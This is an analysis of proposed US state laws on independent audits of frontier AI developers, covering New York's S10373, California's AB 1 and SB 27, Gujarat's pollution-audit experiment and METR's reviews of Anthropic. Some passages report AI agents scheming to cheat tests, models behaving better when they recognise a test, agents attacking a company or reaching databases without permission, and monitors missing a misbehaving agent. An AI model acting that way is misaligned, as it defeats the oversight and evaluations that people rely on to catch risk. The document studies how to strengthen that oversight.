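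The ban on financial stakes seems to expire by accident in 2029. The sentence containing it begins "Prior to January first, two thousand twenty-nine", and the later provisions don't repeat the ban. From 2029 a verifier would need only the "ability to address potential conflicts of interest". A firm that owned shares in a developer could argue that it addressed the conflict by keeping its shareholders off the verification team. DIGIT could reject that argument, and probably would, but the bill doesn't require it to.

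The bill doesn't expressly stop a firm from verifying a framework it helped to write. DIGIT could bar this, since it may impose any requirements it considers reasonably necessary for the "integrity, quality, and/or independence" of the work. The bill's one example of such a requirement is a waiting period before a verifier's former employees may join a frontier developer. As worded, the waiting period could apply to jobs at every frontier developer, including those the firm had never checked. It would be awkward to enforce, because the bill's only sanction would fall on the firm, which doesn't control where its former employees work.

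### No penalty for careless, reckless or dishonest verifiers

S10373 has no clause on a verifier's state of mind, and the words "knowingly", "reckless" and "negligent" don't appear in it. It neither prohibits verifiers from making false statements nor sets a fine for verifiers.

Under the bill, the Attorney General could sue to fine a large frontier developer that "fails to comply with section fourteen hundred twenty-five", the new section on verification. The RAISE Act's existing limits on fines would apply. A developer would risk a fine if it hired no verifier, withheld documents or offered a bonus for a clean report.

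The verifier must publish the summary, but the bill sets no penalty for failing to do so. Only developers can be fined, and a developer's duty to post a link begins when the verifier publishes. If the summary never appeared, the Attorney General would have nobody to sue under the bill. The bill also sets no deadline for finishing the report, so the 60 days might never start.

From 2029, a verifier could lose its accreditation. DIGIT would have to write rules on when and how it may revoke accreditation, so DIGIT, not the legislature, would decide how much a verifier's state of mind matters. It could choose to revoke the accreditation of all three auditors who never opened the test log, including the one who trusted a manager, or only that of the auditor who had read the email admitting that the test never took place. None of the three would face a penalty under the bill before 2029.

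Losing accreditation would hurt a verifier more than losing a designation in California, because no developer could then use the firm for its New York report. DIGIT may therefore be reluctant to revoke accreditation, and it probably could not fine a verifier instead. The RAISE Act expressly lets the office charge developers $1,000 a day for failing to file a disclosure statement, which suggests that legislators spell out such powers when they mean to grant them.

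The RAISE Act preserves remedies under other laws, so verifiers would face some legal risk from those laws. The act also lets a developer argue that someone else was responsible for a catastrophe. A developer sued by victims could blame the verifier that had approved its safety work, although that argument alone would not make the verifier liable.

### The rules DIGIT would write

By July 1, 2028, DIGIT would have to adopt regulations on accreditation and revocation, the access developers must give, the protection of trade secrets and cybersecurity, the minimum contents of a report, and what the public summary must include and may omit. It would have to review the regulations every year. If it thought an update necessary, it would have to consider changes in the market for verifiers, gaps found in practice, and changes in the scientific understanding of catastrophic risk.

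This would let New York raise the quality of audits in a way that Illinois can't. For example, if the reports for 2028 showed that half the verifiers had relied on developers' summaries of their tests, DIGIT could require verifiers to state in their next reports which original records they had read. DIGIT could not send a verifier a list of files to open and then inspect the result, as the PCAOB does, unless it made this a condition of accreditation. The bill doesn't provide for routine inspections or require verifiers to keep working papers.

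DIGIT already has a general power to make rules under the RAISE Act, and may consider additional reporting requirements. A court would probably doubt that these powers let DIGIT require yearly audits, since the legislature removed an audit clause from the same act.

The office is also new. Spangler (2026), in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, reports that Marc Gilman, a former head of compliance at an AI security company, joined as deputy director in September. The office opened its registration portal for developers on November 10, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). Funding should be less of a problem than staffing, because large frontier developers pay the costs of running the act, which would include accrediting verifiers. The sponsor's memo lists the fiscal implications as "TBD".

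If DIGIT adopted its rules on the last permitted day, it would have only six months to receive applications and accredit enough verifiers. If it had accredited none by January 2029, developers would have to hire a verifier but could not lawfully hire anyone, and the bill makes no exception for that case.

### A rule that might need to change

Suppose that in 2030 researchers show that some models recognise safety tests and behave better during them than in ordinary use. This is plausible, since *Lawmakers Behind Strictest US AI Laws Urge Tech Companies to Slow Down* (Gounardes, Bores and colleagues, September 2026) cited reports of AI agents "scheming on how to cheat tests". A developer's test log might then be complete and every result reassuring, even though records of the model's work inside the company showed worse behaviour. Verifiers would need to read a sample of those records.

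Under S10373, DIGIT could make this change itself. It would have the power to specify what access developers must provide, and New York already requires a framework to cover the risk that a model evades oversight during internal use. A new rule would normally involve public notice and comment, so it might take several months.

In Illinois, an auditor could ask for the same records as "reasonably necessary" materials. If the developer replied that its own summary was enough, the auditor would have to accept the summary or persuade the Attorney General to go to court. Otherwise, legislators would have to amend the Act, which can be slow. New York's RAISE Act, for example, will take effect about eighteen months after both houses passed it.

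Speed is therefore a good reason to let an agency set the rules on access and evidence. The Center for Democracy and Technology observes that there is little agreement on the key risks of AI or how they might arise, so any detailed list in a 2026 statute is likely to become outdated.

But an agency can loosen rules as easily as tighten them. DIGIT reports to the superintendent of financial services, whom the governor appoints, so a governor who thought the audits were a nuisance could have the rule on internal records withdrawn without asking the legislature. The PCAOB's new board has already proposed loosening its quality control rules. DIGIT would also depend on a few developers for much of its technical information, and those developers would have a strong interest in keeping access narrow. Frequent revisions would be harder for a verifier with twenty staff to handle than for the developers.

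Rules on conflicts of interest need less updating. A verifier's shareholding in the developer will be as concerning in 2030 as it is now, so the statute should permanently ban such stakes. It should also set the penalties, because an agency may have no power to create them. S10373 gives the office the right role on access and evidence, but leaves too much to the office on independence and misconduct.

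### A companion on the quality of frameworks

Gounardes introduced a second bill on the same day to address weak frameworks, which S10373 would not change. The New York State Senate's *Senate Bill S10456* (2026), also still in committee, would have DIGIT set minimum standards for the frameworks by July 1, 2028, to prevent "unreasonable levels of catastrophic risk". DIGIT would first have to consult academics, civil society, developers and the Attorney General. S10373 requires no such consultation on the rules for verifiers.

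Under the two bills, a verifier would check whether the developer followed its framework but not whether the framework met DIGIT's minimum standards, so DIGIT would have to judge that itself. Even so, together they would come closer than S10373 alone to the final text of California's SB 1047, which would have let an auditor fault a developer for an inadequate protocol.

### The case for the bill, and its prospects

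In his memo on the bill, reproduced in *Require Outside AI Audits*, Gounardes argues that the RAISE Act makes companies follow safety plans but provides no way to verify that they do, so disputes about compliance "play out in the press". He adds that the Attorney General may lack the resources to investigate every company, and that a developer that suspects its rivals of cutting corners has a reason to do the same. He compares verification to the audits that companies' published accounts already undergo.

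The point about rivals is the most persuasive, because a credible report on each developer would let the others check their suspicions. The point about resources is a little weaker than it was in May, because on November 17 Attorney General Letitia James announced a unit to enforce AI safety laws, though EconoTimes reports that it is still hiring. The comparison with company accounts assumes that verifiers will have settled standards to apply, but the bill would give DIGIT until mid-2028 to supply even the basic ones.

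The available objections concern state AI laws in general rather than S10373. A White House official told Spangler that "a patchwork of conflicting state laws would undermine American innovation". In Illinois, TechNet complained about the lack of standards and certification. S10373 would partly address that complaint from 2029, but developers would have to hire verifiers before the office had accredited any.

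What happens next may depend on Governor Hochul's position. *AI regulation will be a key topic in State of the State* (Wilson, 2026) reports that she plans to make the subject prominent in her next annual address, but audits may not be her priority. In September she said that the state could look at "kill switches" for AI, and *AI 'kill switches' and the TERMINATOR Act* (Clark, 2026) describes another new bill that would expand the safeguards due to begin in January. She modelled the final RAISE Act on California's SB 53, and to sign a bill like S10373 she would have to accept a stricter law than California's.

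## California's AB 1: evaluators assigned by the state

Under California's AB 1, the state would assign outside specialists, called embedded evaluators, to work inside the largest developers. Illinois requires large frontier developers to hire an auditor, and New York's S10373 would too, but both let the developer choose the auditor.

AB 1 is not yet law. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who also wrote AB 1405, introduced the bill on December 7, 2026. The legislative session begins in earnest on January 4, 2027, according to White's *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills*, and a federal law could still override parts of the bill.

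Both the outgoing and incoming governors support the idea. In November, Governor Newsom published recommendations for independent safety testing throughout a model's training, development and deployment, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra promised to act quickly in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). Attorney General Rob Bonta is a sponsor of the bill.

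### What the bill would add to SB 53

AB 1, the ASSURE Act, would amend SB 53, which mainly requires developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026), from the Office of Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, argues for going further. During the past year, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Bauer-Kahan's office considers it unclear whether this or any other recent incident was serious enough to require a report under SB 53. Much of what the public knows about such incidents therefore comes from companies that chose to disclose them.

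Under AB 1, developers would have to assess frontier models for catastrophic risk both before using them internally and before releasing them. They would have 24 hours to report a critical safety incident, or one hour if lives were at imminent risk. The state's Office of Emergency Services could issue emergency orders, including ones to suspend a model's training, use or release, according to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026).

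The bill would cover more models than existing state laws do. *RTFB* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on the bill's text, notes that the threshold for a frontier model would fall to 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the present figure. Only large frontier developers, defined in AB 1 as companies that spend more than $100 million a year on frontier research and development, would receive embedded evaluators. A start-up that spends $300 million on research and earns $20 million in revenue would therefore have evaluators under AB 1 but fall outside the Illinois audit duty. A company with $600 million in revenue that spends $80 million on frontier research would be subject to the Illinois duty but would not receive evaluators.

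In a brief summary, Bauer-Kahan's office says the state would assign the evaluators, who would provide independent oversight. The office does not specify there which official would choose them, who would pay them, what they could see or to whom they would report. It also leaves out which ties to a developer would disqualify an evaluator and what would happen to one who was dishonest or reckless. The bill itself has sections on the logistics of embedded evaluators and on penalties, according to Mowshowitz, and legislators may well rewrite both before a vote.

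These details matter because state assignment removes only one source of pressure. An evaluator chosen by the state may still be lenient with a developer that pays her directly, can ask for her replacement or might offer her a job. Legislators can copy existing models for each problem. For job offers, AB 1405 bans auditors from seeking work with a company while they audit it, and New York's S10373 would let an agency impose a waiting period afterwards.

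Lawmakers could punish misconduct by fining reckless or dishonest evaluators, as SB 1047 would have done, or by letting the state remove even careless ones, as AB 1405 does. Embedding evaluators with developers would make recklessness easier to prove. An auditor who has spent months in the same office as the engineers who skipped a test can less plausibly claim that nobody warned her about it than one who visits once a year.

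### Finding a skipped test before release

In the earlier example of an Illinois audit, the developer skipped a promised test before releasing a model in June, and the public learned of it only in November.

An embedded evaluator with access to the test log could notice the missing entry in May, while the developer still had time to run the test. She could also check models that the developer uses only internally. A yearly audit may come too late for these models, since the developer could train one, use it for research and replace it between two audits.

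How the state could act on her warning is less certain. According to Bauer-Kahan's office, emergency orders can be used to contain a critical safety incident or to disclose information relevant to one, and a missing test may not count as an incident. But if the developer had released the model without assessing its catastrophic risk at all, it would have broken a separate duty under AB 1, which the state could enforce without waiting for an accident.

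### SB 27 and the division of computing power

State Senator Josh Becker introduced a companion bill, SB 27, on the same day. The bill, also only a proposal, would limit the share of computing power that the biggest developers devote to frontier research, which would slow the development of more capable models. It would apply to companies that spent more than $1 billion on frontier research and development in the past 12 months and have trained at least one model with more than 10^25 operations.

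These companies would publish monthly reports on how they divide their computing power between reducing risks, research and development, and serving customers. An independent party would have to verify the reports. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing SB 27*, point out that verification would start only on October 1, 2028, 18 months after the limit on research took effect. Until then, the regulator would have no power to audit the figures itself. Lifland and colleagues support the bill and have advised one of its sponsors, the Secure AI Project.

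They also object that the bill counts computing operations but lets each developer choose how to measure them. Suppose a developer's research chips could perform 60 units of work a month and its chips that serve customers could perform 40. The research chips are busy 40 percent of the time and the others 60 percent, so each group actually performs 24 units. Research then accounts for 60 percent of the total measured by capacity, but 50 percent measured by actual use. If the state set the limit at 55 percent (the bill does not yet contain a figure), the developer could comply by choosing to measure actual use.

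A verifier could confirm every number in that report without discovering anything wrong. An auditor who checks a developer against the developer's own framework faces a similar problem, but this one is easier to solve because legislators could prescribe one method for everyone. Sorting the work into categories would remain harder. For example, an experiment on why a model ignores instructions might make the model both safer and more useful, and the developer would have a reason to call it risk reduction.

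The penalties would be heavier than under SB 53, which limits them to $1 million per violation. Lifland and colleagues report that a court could fine a developer for each day of each violation, up to the greater of $1 million or a percentage of worldwide annual revenue. The percentage is still blank. Thirty days of one violation could therefore cost a developer $30 million or more. Such fines would give developers a strong reason to report a low research share, which makes the long wait for verification harder to defend.

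### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on who should choose and pay an auditor comes from Gujarat, a state in western India that requires yearly environmental audits of plants likely to pollute heavily. Ordinarily, each plant chose and paid a private auditor, whose report went to the state's pollution regulator. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan worked with the regulator to test an alternative over two years, and reported the results in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

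The experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers picked 233 of them at random for a new system and left the other 240 under the old one. The new system made several changes at once:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- A central pool paid the auditor a fixed fee, so the plant had no control over the money.
- Independent technical staff returned to some plants, chosen at random, and measured the same pollutants again. Auditors knew that this could happen.
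- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to those of the second team.

Under the old system, auditors wrongly reported about 29 percent of readings as within the legal limit. Auditors under the new system were 80 percent less likely to do this, which implies a rate of about 6 percent. The gap between reported and true violations was especially wide for particulates, the dust and soot from a plant's chimney. Auditors chosen by the plants reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the limit, while the second measurements put the true figure at 59 percent.

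Under the old system, a large share of reported values for particulates sat just below the limit of 150 milligrams per cubic metre, though few of the true values fell in that range. This suggests that many auditors had written down a number that would pass. Under the new system, fewer reported values sat just below the limit and auditors reported higher pollution, though the plants were no dirtier than those under the old system.

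The plants' pollution then fell by 0.21 standard deviations relative to plants under the old system. A standard deviation measures how widely readings usually vary, so this is a modest average change. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, which had the most to fear from an honest report because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for extreme violations.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more truthfully at plants the researchers had assigned them to than at plants that had hired them. The improvement therefore didn't depend on finding more honest or more skilful auditors. This is encouraging for AI, where auditors are few and a state cannot easily replace them.

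But the researchers tested the changes together, so their results don't show how much of the effect came from assignment, payment or the second measurements. A state that chose the evaluators but let developers pay them and never checked their work could not expect the same result.

A related experiment suggests that sending more officials is not enough either. In *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), the same four economists doubled the rate of government inspections at some Gujarat plants, but compliance rose only slightly. The extra inspections went to plants at random and found fewer extreme violators than inspections guided by the regulator's own suspicions. This is a reason for AB 1 to let evaluators choose which records to open, even if the state assigns the evaluators at random.

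### What a second team could check at an AI developer

Gujarat's system worked because a second team could measure the same chimney and get roughly the right answer. Only some claims about AI developers can be checked this way.

| Claim | Could a second team check it? |
|---|---|
| The developer ran its promised test before release | Yes, by reading the test log |
| Half of the developer's computing power went to research | Largely, if both teams use the same method and categories |
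| The model scored below the danger threshold | Partly, by repeating the test on the same version of the model; small changes in the questions may change the score |
| The developer's safeguards are adequate | No; the second team can only give another opinion |

The easiest case is an evaluator who approves tests without reading the log. If the state sent a second team to one developer in five, chosen at random, she would run a real risk of being caught. The state could compare her report with the log and stop assigning her, without having to prove what she had known.

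The state could also pay evaluators for accuracy on such questions, with a bonus for agreeing with the second team. It would have to word its ban on contingent fees carefully, since this bonus depends, in a sense, on the results of the audit. Its purpose is different, though, because it rewards a correct report whether or not the report favors the developer.

Paying evaluators for agreeing with a second team could do harm when they are judging whether safeguards are adequate. They would learn to give the answer they expected from the second team, and anyone who noticed something unusual would lose money by reporting it. It might be better to test evaluators on cases with a known answer. For example, the state could prepare realistic safety records, remove one important test, and see which evaluators noticed. This would measure their care and competence but not their willingness to report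 bad news about a company they depend on.

Pollution is also easier to measure than AI risk. When a factory exceeds a limit by half, the regulator knows how much extra dust it is emitting and can decide how seriously to take it. If a developer skips a test, nobody knows whether the model is dangerous. More honest audits would reveal more broken promises, but their effect on risk would depend on whether keeping those promises makes models safer. The Gujarat results therefore support a prediction of more truthful reporting much better than a prediction of fewer catastrophes.

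There are also far fewer developers than polluting plants. If six organizations could do the work and four of them had recently advised the developer, random assignment would choose between the other two, and the developer could prepare for both. The state could widen the choice by assigning individuals rather than organizations, or by hiring evaluators itself.

### Who should choose, and who should pay

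Evaluators currently "audit systems on behalf of the companies that create them" (Johnson, 2026, *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to protect humans from AI*). The argument for this arrangement is mostly practical. Developers know which evaluators have the right skills, and they are more willing to open their files to people they trust. A company may give an evaluator it did not want only the documents she requests, without suggesting where else to look.

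The Gujarat evidence is a strong reason not to let the auditee choose its auditor, at least for facts that a second team can verify. Gujarat's auditors had access to the plants and could take proper measurements, but many still gave false readings when the plant controlled their income. AI evaluators probably care more about their scientific reputation than small pollution auditors do, and developers may value a credible report. But a bad audit harms an evaluator's reputation only if someone notices it, and under most of the state laws hardly anyone would.

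Developers could still bear the cost without controlling the payment. The state could charge every large frontier developer a yearly fee, pool the money and pay evaluators at a fixed rate. New York already charges large developers for the cost of administering the RAISE Act. A developer would owe the same fee whether the report was damaging or clean, and could not reduce it by asking for a shorter visit.

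This arrangement would make evaluators depend on the state instead. An organization that wanted more assignments might exaggerate small problems to look vigilant, or soften its findings if the governor wanted the industry's support. Random assignment reduces this pressure because officials cannot steer work to a favourite. Requiring the state to give reasons for dropping an evaluator, and putting the rules for the pool in the statute, would reduce it further.

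### Secrets, cost and closeness

Developers could object to embedded evaluators on security grounds. An evaluator might see unreleased models, research plans and test results that explain how to misuse a model. This access would make her an attractive target for a foreign intelligence service, and perhaps for a rival that wanted to hire her. A few evaluators add little to the risk from a company's thousands of employees, but an evaluator may see the work of teams that the company normally keeps apart.

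Embedding evaluators also makes secrets easier to protect in one respect, because they can work on the developer's own machines and no information has to leave the building. The danger is that the developer then controls the evidence, as it may in Illinois if it forbids the auditor to take notes. AB 1 could avoid this by requiring evaluators to keep their working papers in a secure room at the company, with the state also holding a key.

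Cost is a weaker objection. If California assigned four evaluators to each of ten developers, at $600,000 a year per evaluator for pay, equipment and security, the total would be $24 million a year, several times the estimate for AB 1405's register. An equal split would charge each developer $2.4 million, or 2.4 percent of the research budget of the smallest company that AB 1 counts as large. Companies below the threshold would pay nothing for evaluators. Mowshowitz expects some critics to argue that the rules favour the leading laboratories, and replies that the meaningful restrictions fall only on those laboratories.

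The most difficult objection is that evaluators may come to identify with the people they work beside. They eat with the company's staff, depend on its engineers for explanations and hear its reasons for taking shortcuts. In 2009 David Beim, a professor of finance, reviewed the Federal Reserve Bank of New York's record before the financial crisis and found that its examiners had been too deferential to the banks they supervised. Those examiners were public employees, so the problem can arise even where the company neither chooses nor pays the examiner.

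The usual way to keep inspectors and auditors independent is to rotate them. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which has stationed resident inspectors at power plants since the 1970s, limits how long each may stay at one site, and the lead partner auditing a company's accounts must leave after five years. Frequent rotation is more awkward in AI because it makes the security problem worse. An evaluator who moved to Anthropic after two years at OpenAI would arrive knowing a direct competitor's plans.

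California could have evaluators spend a year in a state office between developers, after which much of what they knew would be out of date. It could also leave them in place for longer and rely on the second team, whose members would visit briefly and have no colleagues at the company to protect. If an embedded evaluator had taken a friendly manager's word that the test for biological weapons risk took place, a visitor could check the log in an afternoon to see whether it had.

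## What outside reviewers of AI developers have been able to check

Anthropic has already brought outside evaluators into its offices voluntarily. In October 2026 it gave six employees of METR, a nonprofit evaluation group, workspace, company equipment and the use of internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can still require METR to redact sensitive findings. The company describes the access as "employee-like" in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) and says it is also working with SecureBio and Accenture. METR publishes the terms of its access along with its conclusions, so its reviews of Anthropic show fairly well what an outsider can establish.

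### A review of one document

In its risk reports, Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. Part of its August *Risk Report* (2026) covers misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. The argument there rests on eight claims, most of them about probability. For example, Anthropic considers it "very unlikely" that its models have severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed, and "somewhat likely" that its safeguards would prevent a catastrophe if they did.

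Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They read only the company's internal version of the report, and they call their review "relatively lightweight". METR had agreed to do it before Anthropic offered employee-like access. A reviewer who has only the report can judge whether a test was a good one but cannot check the logs to confirm that it took place.

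Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it, but required no redactions. METR made minor changes after hearing the company's comments but kept all its conclusions.

The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low as of July 2026. They based this mainly on the models' limited abilities, and less on the safeguards or how Anthropic had trained the models. They called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that the methods behind the conclusion would reveal a higher risk if there were one. This is weak reassurance, because it will no longer hold as the models become more capable.

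After seeing some examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, Jurkovic and colleagues thought that Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. An outsider who sees the full text can therefore correct a misleading impression, but the public has to rely on METR's account of what the withheld examples show. The Illinois Attorney General will be in much the same position as the public, because the Attorney General can ask a developer only for a redacted audit report.

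### More access, less to show

In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report, which argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research and development. Part of the evidence was a survey of how people used the model. METR objected to the survey's small sample, its coarse questions and the way Anthropic had framed it. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR decided that the evidence did not support the conclusion, but accepted it because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model. It published its original review alongside an updated one that anticipated Anthropic's corrections, so readers can see what changed.

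By November, METR had much more information. Anthropic supplied the private version of the August report and extensive other data for METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk was low, but thought it plausible that the models of mid-July had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold.

On the same day, METR published its findings on how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that publishing it could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, disclose that Anthropic had used its redaction rights, and list the important evidence it could not discuss.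 The report adds that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations, which makes the redactions matter more because readers can't tell whether METR chose the right one.

METR published all of its October review, for which it saw little, but had to leave out most of its best evidence in November, when it saw a great deal. A state that requires deep access should expect the same trade-off between what auditors see and what they can publish.

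METR has worked with other developers too. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in its pilot study of the risks from AI agents working inside the companies, described in *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). In *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, Rein and Kaufman (2026) reported weaknesses in how OpenAI monitors its own agents. In each case the developer had agreed to give the reviewers access, but an auditor in Illinois will have a legal right to whatever is "reasonably necessary" for the audit.

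### METR's money and its ties

METR takes no money from AI companies. Its funding comes from foundation and individual donations and a small contract with the European AI Office. It can't accept gifts from employees of frontier developers or gifts made at their direction. In an earlier post, METR's founder, writing as elizabethbarnes, said the group was then open to donations from some lab employees and was "definitely not immune from conflicting incentives".

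It does accept free use of the companies' models for research, engineering and evaluations. A developer annoyed by a review could withdraw that access without breaking any promise to pay. A ban on contingent fees, like the one in Illinois, might cover free use that depended on a good result, but an unspoken threat to withdraw access would be very hard to prove.

Apollo Research, by contrast, generally charges developers a market rate, according to *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025). It refuses pay that depends on the outcome, takes no separate grants or investments from organizations it evaluates, and doesn't let staff work on evaluations of developers in which they have a financial interest. Both groups' policies fit the Illinois rules on money, so those rules do little to settle the best way to fund an auditor.

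Outside reviewers' more awkward ties to AI companies are personal. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, quotes this disclosure and argues that METR would probably have to recuse itself if it followed the independence rules for accountants. Gyges also objects that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reports that other critics have attacked evaluators for their closeness to the effective altruism movement.

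*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) examines AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organizations. Its checklist of possible conflicts includes whether anyone on the evaluation also works for the developer or a direct competitor. During METR's November assessment, one evaluator was in talks with Anthropic about a job, and METR could still answer no. Bak-Coleman took this example from METR's own disclosures. He compares AEF-1 with the journal *PNAS*, which asks authors about competing interests over the previous four years. From 2029, California's AB 1405 will forbid such job talks while the person is taking part in a covered audit.

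Bak-Coleman also raises a conflict of interest that the state laws mostly overlook, in which a developer's competitor owns part of its auditor. In November OpenAI named the company Goodfire as one of its embedded assessors, and Anthropic had invested in Goodfire in 2025. If Anthropic still holds the shares, AEF-1 requires Goodfire to disclose them but doesn't disqualify Goodfire. The Illinois ban wouldn't either, since it covers only stakes between the auditor and the developer under audit. An auditor partly owned by a competitor might be too harsh, and a developer could use the ownership to discredit a fair report.

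None of this shows that METR has been lenient with anyone. It has publicly told Anthropic that the company's evidence was inadequate and that the company may have missed its own warning threshold. But nobody can know what a reviewer without these ties would have written.

### Four levels of assurance

METR said at the start of its October review that the reviewers had seen only one document. Brundage and colleagues want every audit to come with a grade that conveys this kind of information, and they propose four "AI Assurance Levels" (AALs).

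The proposed audits are broader than those in the state laws. They would cover deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by the AI, theft of models or data, and social harms such as addiction to AI. For each, the auditor would verify the company's claims and compare its practices with its own policies, the law and industry best practice. The auditor would look at the whole company, including its hardware, its decision-making and the models it uses only internally, because tests of a single model can miss dangers that arise elsewhere.

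| Level | What the auditor relies on | Feasible in January 2026? | How the auditor might treat a log of safety tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Largely what the company provides, mainly about a particular system | Yes, the best existing practice | Accept a summary of it |
| AAL-2 | More non-public information about the company as a whole, and fewer of its statements on trust | A near-term goal for the leading developers | Read it |
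| AAL-3 | Access to the full range of systems and processes, with fewer assumptions | No | Compare it with other records |
| AAL-4 | Enough access to rule out serious deception by the company | No | Establish that nobody had forged it |

The last column is an illustration and does not come from the proposal. Auditors could have access to the inner workings of models, training processes, how computing power is divided, records of decisions and interviews with staff, with greater access at higher levels. A few members of the audit team could read the most sensitive material on site under a strict confidentiality agreement. Conclusions would lapse when the facts behind them changed, so a finding that rested on the limited abilities of July's models would not carry over to the next release.

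METR's October review ranks near the bottom of this scale because the reviewers accepted the company's account of its evidence without checking it. The review by the six employees inside Anthropic might reach AAL-2 if they can see how the company makes its decisions as well as how its models behave.

To control quality, Brundage and colleagues want the government to give final approval to the standards of their proposed "auditor of auditors". They also want an accreditation programme with several grades, and published assessments of audit quality. Developers would help pay for these assessments, along with philanthropists, investors and insurers, so the conflict of interest that arises when developers pay their auditors would also affect the assessments. Standard contract terms would make it harder for a developer to shop around for a friendly auditor, and people would have to wait before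 moving from a developer to an auditor or from an auditor to a developer.

Many of the writers have an interest in the growth of auditing. Miles Brundage works at AVERI, an institute set up to promote such audits, and others work at METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which evaluate models. One works at UL Solutions, which sells testing and certification, and two work at the AI Underwriting Company, an insurance business. Several of these employers would gain work or influence if legislators adopted the proposal. Only Brundage, the corresponding author, is responsible for every claim. The paper acknowledges that nobody can yet deliver the top two levels, though it also asks for money to develop them.

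### A year of California's law

The Carnegie Endowment's November report offers little reassurance about how well developers have followed the frameworks they publish under SB 53. Ziosi and her coauthors wrote it to guide the law's implementation, but more than a year after the law passed, they still treat some basic matters as choices for California to make. These include which companies such rules should cover, how detailed a framework should be and how officials should sort incident reports.

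They do report that some of the dangers have become real. Models have found and exploited unknown flaws in software, and have gained access to outside databases without permission. They also want developers to report serious incidents to the government more fully. (Two contributors have since joined leading developers, one Anthropic and the other OpenAI, and another has gone to the state office that receives the incident reports.)

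The open question about detail matters most for an auditor, since vague promises are hard to check. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was giving her own views, thinks the problem extends beyond frameworks. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), she argues that companies' claims about the loss of control over AI are "far too high-level and imprecise" for anyone to verify or disprove cleanly. She worries that talk of auditing is premature, and would rather have outsiders investigate the risks directly and publish as much of their evidence as they can. Other scientists could then tell a good evaluator from an overly friendly one.

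Cotra's method would provide a check on auditors without a regulator, but it depends on how much the developer allows the evaluator to publish. Anthropic's redactions in November show how serious that limit can be. PCAOB inspectors, by contrast, can read an accounting firm's files in private.

### Standards an auditor could use today

The Illinois Act requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards". In accounting, the phrase refers to specific texts because recognised bodies write the standards. The AICPA writes them for audits of private companies, and the PCAOB for audits of listed ones. An auditor of a frontier developer, however, can choose among documents that cover different things.

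- The AICPA's attestation standards tell an accountant how to plan an examination, gather evidence and report on matters other than company accounts. They require suitable criteria to measure against, but someone else has to supply the criteria for AI.
- ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard, sets requirements for how a company manages AI, such as assigning responsibilities and assessing risks. A companion, ISO/IEC 42006, deals with the bodies that certify companies against it.
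- The AI Risk Management Framework of the National Institute of Standards and Technology is voluntary guidance on governing, identifying, measuring and managing risks. It is advice to organizations rather than a procedure for auditing them.
- The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI describes what developers who sign it should put in their safety frameworks and reports. It is closest to the subject, but its commitments are the developer's.
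- AEF-1 sets minimum conditions for independent evaluations, including disclosure of conflicts of interest.
- The assurance levels of Brundage and colleagues would grade how much confidence an audit justifies. They remain a proposal.

Suppose two auditors examine the developer that skipped its test for biological weapons risk. One works from ISO/IEC 42001, finds that the company has a sound process for assessing risks, and samples some records that happen not to cover the missing test. The other aims for AAL-2, compares every promised test with the log, and finds the gap. Both can say they followed a published standard, and the Illinois Act does not settle which of them did what the law requires.

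Choosing one document would not be enough, because the documents leave out the hardest questions. They do not cover how many times an auditor should repeat a test whose score changes with the wording, whether she should read the model's full answers or only the totals, or what she should do if the model seems to recognise that it is being tested. An auditor who doubts that a company's stock exists can check the warehouse. But according to Cotra, there is no settled method for measuring whether a powerful model would try to escape human control, and it is hard to tell whether training has merely taught models to do well on the existing tests.

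### Proving that an auditor was reckless

In a hypothetical case that is harder than the unopened log, a developer claims that its monitoring catches AI agents that misbehave inside the company. The auditor reads the developer's report on the monitoring, finds the figures plausible and approves the claim without asking for the underlying records. Six months later the monitoring misses an agent that does serious damage, and the state sues the auditor under a law that punishes reckless disregard.

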